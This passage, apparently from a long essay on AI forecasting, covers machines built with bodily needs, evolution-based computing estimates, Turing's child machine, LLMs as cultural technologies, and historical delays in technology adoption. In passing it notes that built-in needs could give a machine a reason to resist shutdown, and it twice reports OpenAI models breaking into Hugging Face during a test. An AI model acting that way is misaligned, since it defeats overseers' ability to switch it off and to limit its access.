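If caring comes from having a body to maintain, engineers could try to build a machine that has one. Kingson Man and Damasio proposed this in 2019 in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, energy and chemistry within survivable limits. Man and Damasio suggested building robots from soft materials full of sensors to detect pressure and damage throughout the body. Such a robot would have to maintain itself and would judge events partly by how they affected its condition. They hoped that this vulnerability would give the robot a source of motivation and something like feelings.

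A basic version of a need is easy to program. If T is the target level of a robot's battery and x is its present level, the need is the distance between them, D = |T − x|, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D. With a target of 80%, charging from 40% to 60% gives a reward of 20, while charging from 80% to 100% gives a reward of −20. The same action is good or bad depending on the robot's condition, just as food appeals to a hungry person but not to one who has eaten too much.

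Jaeger would object that an engineer chose the 80%, so the need belongs to the engineer. A functionalist can reply that people did not choose their normal body temperature either, yet they care about having a fever. Jaeger still has a fair point about the rest of the machine, because a human body makes and repairs the organs that control its temperature, while the robot gets its battery from a factory. If robots could make and replace their own parts, this contrast would be much weaker, and Seth's reasons for doubting that machines can feel would be weaker too.

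There is less reason to expect needs would make a machine better at abstract problems, since AI systems helped disprove both conjectures without having to keep themselves alive. Needs might be more useful to a robot that has to look after itself for months far from any engineer. They would also give a machine a reason to resist being switched off, so developers who want Good's docile machine may prefer to leave them out.

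## Minds as products of evolution, upbringing and culture

Natural selection shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years. Each person then spends a childhood learning, and much of what a child learns is language and ideas that earlier generations worked out. Some critics object that forecasters leave out this history when they treat a mind as a certain amount of computing power plus the right program.

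### What evolution spent

Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second covers running a brain, not the long search that produced its design. Chalmers draws on the same search as evidence that AI is possible. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out his argument as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
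3. Therefore people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

One reason to accept the second step is that engineers might rerun evolution on a fast enough computer. Shulman and Bostrom roughly estimated the computing power this would take. If each of the world's about 10¹⁹ insects has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total, and all other animals might raise that to 10²⁵. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running a billion times faster than life, and a simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second. The computer must therefore perform 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second.

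They give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the models of neurons are, although the numbers they list put the low end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and a century at that pace would bring the supercomputer only to 10³¹.

Evolution, however, is an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Much of natural selection acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought that a search aimed at intelligence might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody could say which.

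In practice, AI developers built language models without simulating evolution. A year of computing at 10³⁷ operations per second is more than 10¹⁹ times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4. GPT-4 needed so much less partly because it learned from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved. The amount of computation needed to simulate evolution is therefore a weak objection to forecasts about language and mathematics. It is a better objection to forecasts about balance and touch, which evolution also refined but which people have hardly described in writing.

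### Whether our own existence is evidence

Shulman and Bostrom argue that the evolution of intelligence on Earth may not tell us how hard intelligence is to produce. Even if it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, anyone who wonders about the matter will be living on a planet where it did. This leaves a gap in a simple argument for the second step, that intelligence can't be extremely hard to produce if a blind process produced it.

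Philosophers disagree about whether our existence counts as evidence in such cases. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, and you are one of them. On the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. Somebody exists either way, so heads and tails remain equally likely. On the self-indication assumption, you should also favour possibilities in which more people exist, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

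The self-indication assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily so heavily that hardly any biological evidence could outweigh it. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this view. But the assumption has the strange consequence that anyone who allows the slightest chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does. It also seems wrong to decide how hard brains are to evolve without looking at any animals.

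Shulman and Bostrom do look at animals for evidence that intelligence evolved more than once. Our existence guarantees only that it evolved once, among our own ancestors. Yet octopuses remember, signal to each other and use tools, and the last ancestor they share with us was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. A crow named Betty, from another separate line, bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Fairly clever animals have therefore evolved several times from ancestors with very simple nervous systems. But the nervous system itself evolved only once, so it could still have been a fluke, and no other surviving line has reached human-level intelligence.

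The timing of evolution provides another clue, which the economist Robin Hanson explained with an analogy. Many people each have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, but some of the locks usually take ten or a hundred hours. Almost everyone fails. The few who succeed spend about the same time on each of the hard locks, however much those locks differ in difficulty, and have about that much time left at the end.

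The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so roughly 80% of that time had passed when people appeared. If evolution had to pass n very unlikely steps, then among planets that complete them all while still habitable, the share that finish within the first 80% of the time is 0.8ⁿ, which is 21% for seven steps and about 1% for twenty. A long series of lucky accidents is therefore improbable. On the same model, at most one such step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, though it could still matter a great deal if it was the step to language.

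Chalmers replied that these doubts leave the evolutionary argument in "a secondary role", behind his argument from simulating a brain. The evolutionary argument was meant to show that machine intelligence is possible, and didn't predict when it would arrive. Forecasters in 2026 need the argument even less, because AI systems that disprove mathematical conjectures have directly shown that machine intelligence is possible for abstract problems.

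### Turing's child machine

Each person's mind is also shaped by their own history, which Alan Turing took into account. In his 1950 article *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he suggested that engineers should build a "child machine" and educate it, rather than write a program to imitate an adult mind. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, and he expected the process to be faster than evolution.

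Turing knew that the machine could not have a normal childhood. It would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to go out and fill the coal scuttle, and other children would make fun of it at school. But he didn't think this mattered much. He cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child and became a writer, as evidence that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

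Today's language models resemble Turing's plan in some ways. Their parameters start out random, so they begin nearly blank, like the notebook to which he compared a child's brain. Developers also use rewards in the later stages of training, as he proposed. But a model learns mostly from a vast amount of text that it can't question, while a child asks, points, experiments and gets answers suited to what she has just said.

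Language models also need far more language than children do. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train models on as many words as a child hears, estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is over 100,000 times as many as a child hears by twelve, even at the high end of the estimate.

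A natural explanation is that children also learn by seeing and touching the things people talk about. This can't be the whole explanation, since blind children also learn to speak fluently without anything like a trillion words. Evolution may also have given babies a better way to learn, in which case Turing was wrong about the blank sheets and the history of the species explains part of what happens in each childhood.

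The gap also depends on what the learner has to learn. In BabyLM's 2023 contest, which largely tested grammar, the best models trained on about 100 million words beat some models trained on trillions. Much of the remaining text probably goes into learning facts, and language models learn far more about tax law or organic chemistry than any twelve-year-old does.

The gap in learning efficiency matters most to forecasters where data are scarce. Developers need to train a model only once and can then copy it, so inefficient learning is tolerable when data are plentiful. It is a serious handicap when a model has to learn from a dozen failed experiments or pick up the unwritten habits of one office. Someone who expects AI to do that kind of work soon has to assume that developers will either close the gap or find a way to produce the missing data.

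### Values and culture

Even a well-designed brain with a good childhood would achieve little on its own. The National Humanities Center's *Contemplating Singularity* notes that human brains have hardly changed in size or, as far as anyone can tell, in structure since our species appeared 100,000 to 200,000 years ago. In that time people went from stone tools to computers, largely because they could store knowledge outside their heads, above all in writing. This is a strong objection to timelines based on the brain's computing power, since that power can't explain why some people proved theorems when earlier people with the same kind of brain had no numerals.

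The essay borrows from Deacon, who argues that culture shaped even the brain. Early human ancestors who hunted in groups needed lasting agreements about who was whose partner and who owed food to whom. An animal call can point to a leopard, but a promise has no shape or location to point at, so these ancestors needed symbols. In Deacon's account, the use of symbols then favoured individuals whose brains handled them well. He calls this shift to symbols the human singularity and places it before the large brain.

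In 2012, two of Chalmers's critics applied this kind of thinking to AI. One of them, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn, held that intelligence is more than information processing and feared that AI would leave out culture. Chalmers answered that he had not equated the two in his argument, and that engineers could build in a culture just as they could a body. He also objected that Nunn had not engaged with his premises. That objection is fair, because a critic who says that culture is essential must explain why a machine could not acquire one.

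Heylighen argued that people's values come from evolution, culture and experience, and that a designer cannot put them into a machine simply by specifying them. Without values, a machine cannot determine which of its countless possible actions are worth taking.

Judging by language models, he seems to have been right about decrees but too pessimistic about machines. A model can evidently absorb a culture's manners, even ones its makers don't want. The emotion patterns that steer Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices came mostly from human writing, not from rules written by engineers. A clearer case is talkie, a model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained only on English text from before 1931. They warn that it reflects the culture and values of that text and can offend modern users. They used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks from the period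 to teach it to converse. But they also used a modern Claude model to judge its answers, and after this training an early version spoke in listicles, the numbered lists common on websites.

Heylighen could reply that these values are second-hand, because a model has only read about people who lied and suffered for it, whereas a person who values honesty has usually had that experience. That may make a model's values shallower or less stable, but it does not stop the model from preferring some options to others. His argument about slower self-improvement depends only on whether the model has such preferences.

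### A library that answers back

The usual reply to the critique from culture is that language models inherit human history through text. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans accept much of this reply but draw a different conclusion. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), they argue that a large model is a new way for people to use what other people know. They class it with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a mistake to call it an early form of intelligent agent.

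They explain the idea with prices. The price of tin condenses what thousands of miners, shippers and manufacturers know into one number, which a buyer can act on without learning anything about mining. The number leaves out a great deal, such as pollution, but it is useful because it is much simpler than the facts behind it. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of writing into a form people can use, losing some information in the process. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers whose ratings helped train the model.

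Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, and calls language models "a new form of information retrieval". He also lists the forms in which culture travels, including speech, diagrams, handmade models and watching someone do a job. Text captures only some of these, so even a model that had read everything would miss part of the culture, such as what an apprentice learns by watching a violin maker but could not find in any book.

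According to Farrell and colleagues, large models lack the ability that makes culture grow. People and other animals act on a changing world, build new models of it, correct them and form new goals. Imitation is worthwhile only because somebody innovates. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine could not do this one day, but say that today's large models are a different kind of thing and that making them bigger will not change that. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) repeat in *AI as Social Technology* that treating large models as "self-motivated agents in the making" is a category error.

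The comparison with print and markets is useful for forecasting social change because it draws attention to who will own the models and which institutions will have to adapt. It is less convincing as an argument that models can do only so much. Markets are social technologies, yet they regularly produce results that no trader planned or understood. Language models also act as agents. The ones that broke into Hugging Face did more than retrieve information, even if they had no goals of their own.

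Farrell and colleagues' claim about innovation is better supported, since Epoch AI also found that models tend to reuse existing ideas. The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to classify. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of a feature in *Nature*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan considers the disproof of Erdős's conjecture a real conceptual advance. He says the AI introduced some small new abstractions in reaching its answer, but was combining ideas already in the mathematical literature. He does not compare the advance with what Einstein did.

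### Could a machine of 1911 find general relativity?

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed testing whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, as quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. The test would distinguish an AI that can add to a culture from one that only inherits it.

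The 1911 date gives the machine a considerable head start. By then Einstein had published special relativity, proposed that a person in a closed lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration, and predicted that gravity bends light. The mathematics of curved spaces had also been published. The machine would still have to work out that this mathematics described gravity, and then find the right equations.

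Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that a language model could not do it. A researcher at Google DeepMind like Hassabis, he distinguishes three kinds of reasoning:

- **Deduction** applies a known rule to a case, as in a proof.
- **Induction** finds a rule in many examples.
- **Abduction** proposes a new explanation for something puzzling.

Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction. A model given Einstein's starting assumptions could plausibly derive their consequences. But nobody could have deduced the assumptions, and there were too few observations to find them by induction. Einstein had to make a "jump", which Zahavy thinks current models are structurally unable to make. He suggests they would need a realistic simulation of the physical world to experiment with, somewhat as Einstein imagined himself in a lift.

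His account of Einstein is persuasive, but one discovery cannot rule out other ways of making such a jump. A model might generate thousands of possible assumptions and derive the consequences of each. It would then need some way to tell which ones deserved attention, and culture may provide one. The writer Ian Leslie observes that great scientists often have convictions that guide their search before they have the data to guide it. Michael Faraday believed that God had made nature orderly, so he expected separate forces to be connected, and Einstein was sure that the universe was a unified whole. If Leslie is right, the values Heylighen describes are part of how scientists make discoveries.

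Researchers have begun to train models on old text. *GPT-1905* was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers published before 1905, so its training data doesn't include special relativity. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then gave it descriptions of later experiments and of Einstein's lift thought experiment. Most of its answers only imitated the language of old physics, but 张 reports that one described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon.

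Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of text. Levine and colleagues tested whether it could learn to program, although nobody had built a digital computer by 1930. They showed it a few short Python programs and asked for new ones. Its correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best one, it was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, but discovering relativity would take far more.

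These experiments also show how hard it is to run the test fairly. Libraries misdate books, and later editors add introductions and footnotes. Talkie learned about Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite a filter meant to remove anything written after 1930. In a real 1911 test, one stray footnote about Einstein could reveal the answer.

Hints are a problem too. Hla's choice of the lift relied on hindsight, and in 1911 nobody could have told a machine which thought experiment to dwell on. Scoring matters for the same reason. In the programming test, a model got credit for a problem if any one of its 100 attempts was right. If a machine had given a physicist in 1911 a hundred theories of gravity, one of them correct, the physicist would not have known which to believe. To pass fairly, the machine must choose its own best answer and defend it.

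A failure would be hard to interpret as well, because old text is scarce. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Less survives from before 1911. A model trained on so little could fail because it was weak in general, so its failure would reveal little about whether a stronger model could make discoveries. Einstein had read far less than any of these models. The test therefore measures how much a learner can get from limited data, which is what separates children from language models.

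Mullainathan and his colleagues avoided the problem of old books by using artificial data. They gave a model the orbits of many simulated planets, all obeying Newton's law of gravity, and checked whether it had found the law. The model had learned something about the orbits, but according to 张 it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system, whereas Newton saw that one law covered every case. Keyon Vafa, who led related work with Mullainathan, says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the team asked only whether AI had so far progressed from making good predictions to understanding the world, not whether it ever could.

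Passing the 1911 test without leaks or hints would be strong evidence that a machine can add to a culture as its greatest members have. Forecasts of automated AI research assume much less ability. Most progress in AI has come from many people combining and improving known ideas, and a machine could speed that up considerably without being able to come up with general relativity.

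## The delay between invention and social change

Even if AI speeds up research, most people's lives change only after companies turn the results into products and people learn to work with them. Someone who says that AI will transform the economy by 2035 could be relying on any of four dates:

1. **Capability:** a machine first does the task in a laboratory or a test.
2. **Product:** a company sells something that does the task well enough for customers to pay.
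3. **Wide use:** about half of the people or firms that could use the product do so.
4. **Economic change:** output, wages or employment depart measurably from their earlier trend.

Forecasters often have evidence about when a technology will be invented and draw conclusions about when it will change society. Someone can be good at predicting the first and bad at predicting the second. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, published an essay on what 2026 would look like. Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the essay's technical predictions were "eerily accurate", but that its predictions about social effects mostly didn't get even the direction right. Kokotajlo conceded the point.

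### Electric motors and the factory

The economic historian Paul David studied this delay in a 1990 article on the dynamo, or electric generator, and the computer. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that someone in 1900 could have been just as puzzled by electricity. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) reports that only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb.

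Factories were also slow to change. The table combines figures from David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) with later ones from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). Both works date the first central power stations to the early 1880s or build on that date.

| Year | Share of US factory power that was electric |
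|---|---|
| End of the 1880s | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

The first power stations opened in 1881, but American manufacturing productivity did not surge until 1919, 38 years later. For about three decades before then, output relative to the labour and capital used grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew by over 5% a year.

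The delay was so long because an electric motor brought little benefit in a factory designed for steam. A steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, owners kept the shafts and used electric motors to turn sections of them, an arrangement called group drive. The large savings came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories. Managers could arrange the machines in the order the work required and alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

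Few owners wanted to scrap a working steam-powered factory to get these savings. Electricity from regional utilities also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914–17, and architects and engineers had to learn the new designs one factory at a time.

The history shows that redesign took decades, but electricity was not the only cause of the surge that followed. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. An online digest of David's 1990 article, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, reports that he could link about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

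David's comparison with computers held up well, since American productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s. He also thought computers might be harder to absorb than motors. A factory building eventually wears out and its owner has to choose a new design, but a company can keep using its old records and procedures indefinitely.

### Brooks's four time scales

Rodney Brooks extends the argument to other technologies in his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He thinks people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds.

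New research ideas usually take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take far longer. Researchers published the first mathematical models of neurons in 1943, but neural networks did not take over image recognition until 2012, and today's language models took another decade. Once an idea works, a "gold rush" begins, with major variations every six months or so. Hype moves even faster. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later nearly all the AI advertisements he could find were for agents.

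He says software takes twenty years or more to deploy at scale, and hardware such as driverless cars takes longer. A technology must then be in use at scale for more than fifty years before it reshapes the economy. Someone who has watched only the gold rush may expect the other processes to move as fast.

The distinction is useful, but the numbers depend on which start and end dates Brooks chooses. He measures the spread of the operating system Linux from its creation in 1991 to its adoption by Microsoft in 2012. Microsoft sold the competing system, Windows, so it was likely to be among the last to adopt Linux. His figure of fifty years also seems long compared with David's figures. Electric light spread from 3% to half of American homes in about 25 years, and factory productivity surged less than forty years after the first power stations.

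A reader asked whether the cycles might be getting shorter, so that AI would need ten years where cars needed fifty. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that the reader wanted to live at a special moment in history. Some enthusiasts may want that, but it doesn't answer the question. On the other side, oliviahelens similarly suspects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that people like the idea of slow change because they want it to be true. Neither side's hopes have any bearing on how fast companies will reorganise.

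### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain more fully what slows adoption. They argue that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when developers build it, and that each stage on the way has its own speed limit. They compare AI to electricity, and by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They restated the argument that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and are expanding it into a book for 2027.

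Developers first have to turn a model into a reliable product. Users then have to learn what it is good for. Finally, organisations and laws have to change, which often requires many people to agree. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides based on the essay, gives examples of the earlier stages: a language model is a capability, a code editor built on it is a product, and people making simple apps for themselves are early adopters.

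Better technology does not remove the later limits. American air traffic controllers still depend on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved can see the harm in failing to modernise. Users can also be slow to adopt new tools. Nearly a year after AI companies released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. But use rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT switch to such a model automatically, which shows that a barrier can disappear quickly.

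Narayanan and Kapoor say that a technical breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, because they expect even rapidly improving AI to have slow effects. This makes the view hard to test against benchmark results, but they also make predictions that can be tested in other ways. They expect the world of 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

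They apply the same reasoning to Good's loop, arguing that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, since an AI cannot overcome outside bottlenecks by improving its own design. A shortage of chips is one such bottleneck, but the slow reform of hospitals or courts is not, because a laboratory can build a better model without waiting for them to change.

### From more code to more software

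Software is the best place to look for a delay today, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much developers' output rose after they adopted each generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

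| Output | Multiple of level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. This comparison slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate how the newest agents, which cannot release software themselves, affected releases. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

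Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the human work that comes after the coding, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human work is 0.25. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero it cannot do so at all. In a simplified version with one stage, let X be the amount of code and H the amount of human work on it, both starting at 1 and equally important. Then

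output = (½·X^(−3) + ½·H^(−3))^(−1/3).

If the code doubles and the human work stays the same, output rises by 21%, and even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. To double output, the company has to double both the code and the human work.

More new apps appeared in the main app stores from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, where AI might be helping more.

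*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one such company's records to follow 802 of its developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their approved pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The changes also got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

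AI accounted for only part of that increase. The study's main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%, but two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically reliable. The company was also an unusually favourable case, since it set no limit on its engineers' AI spending.

The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, but engineers were also checking less, so some faults may have stayed in the program unnoticed. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and many of the reviews were approvals without a comment.

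The gains also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also used newer programming tools, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the pattern resembles that of the factories, where owners who could build from scratch gained the most from motors.

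### Reasons to expect a shorter delay

AI has spread much faster than electricity did. More than a billion people use it, only four years after the release of ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were writing about a third of new software functions with AI's help, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. These figures concern the third date, though, and many people can use a technology without changing how they work. An office where everyone uses a chatbot to write the same reports as before is at a stage comparable to group drive in factories.

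Brooks accepts that an extra copy of software costs almost nothing but says that businesses still take decades to change their habits. In his examples, people had to do all the work of changing, but AI might do some of it. Factory architects had to gain experience one building at a time, whereas a company can train a model once and copy it to every office, where it could rewrite old programs and teach the staff.

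Some evidence suggests that AI can relieve a bottleneck it has created. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviews rose from 19% to 84% of changes, and overtook human reviews soon after the order to double output. Nobody has shown that the automated reviews are as good as human ones. AI can't change a law or accept legal responsibility for a patient, so it is likely to shorten the delay much more in programming than in medicine.

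Past delays give only a rough idea of how long this one might be. Factory productivity surged 38 years after the first power stations. American productivity picked up around 1997, about 27 years after the first microprocessor. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the same intervals would end in 2060 and 2049. The second delay was shorter, as Brooks's reader suggested, but two cases are too few to show a trend. The second delay would also be longer than the first if it were counted from the first electronic computers of the 1940s.

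### Which forecasts the delay limits

The historical delay is a strong objection to forecasts of sudden change in the whole economy. If Kurzweil's Singularity in 2045 means that ordinary life will have changed completely, AI would have to change more in the 23 years after ChatGPT's release than electricity did in 38. The delay also separates what AI can do from how widely it is used. The AI Futures Project gives a substantial chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028, but even if it is right, most offices could still be fully staffed that year.

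The delay has much less effect on when AI will reach a given ability, or on whether it will speed up AI research. A laboratory can use a new model the day it is ready, without finding customers or waiting for the law to change, though it still has to check the model's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects, and found traces of AI in at least 17% of recent pull requests. People tended to review code less as the signs of automation increased. But a laboratory can decide by itself to accept the risk of less review, so a Superhuman AI Researcher could be at work there years before economists see any effect on national productivity.

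Slow adoption does not protect people from every danger either. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, although Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks appear when AI is deployed.
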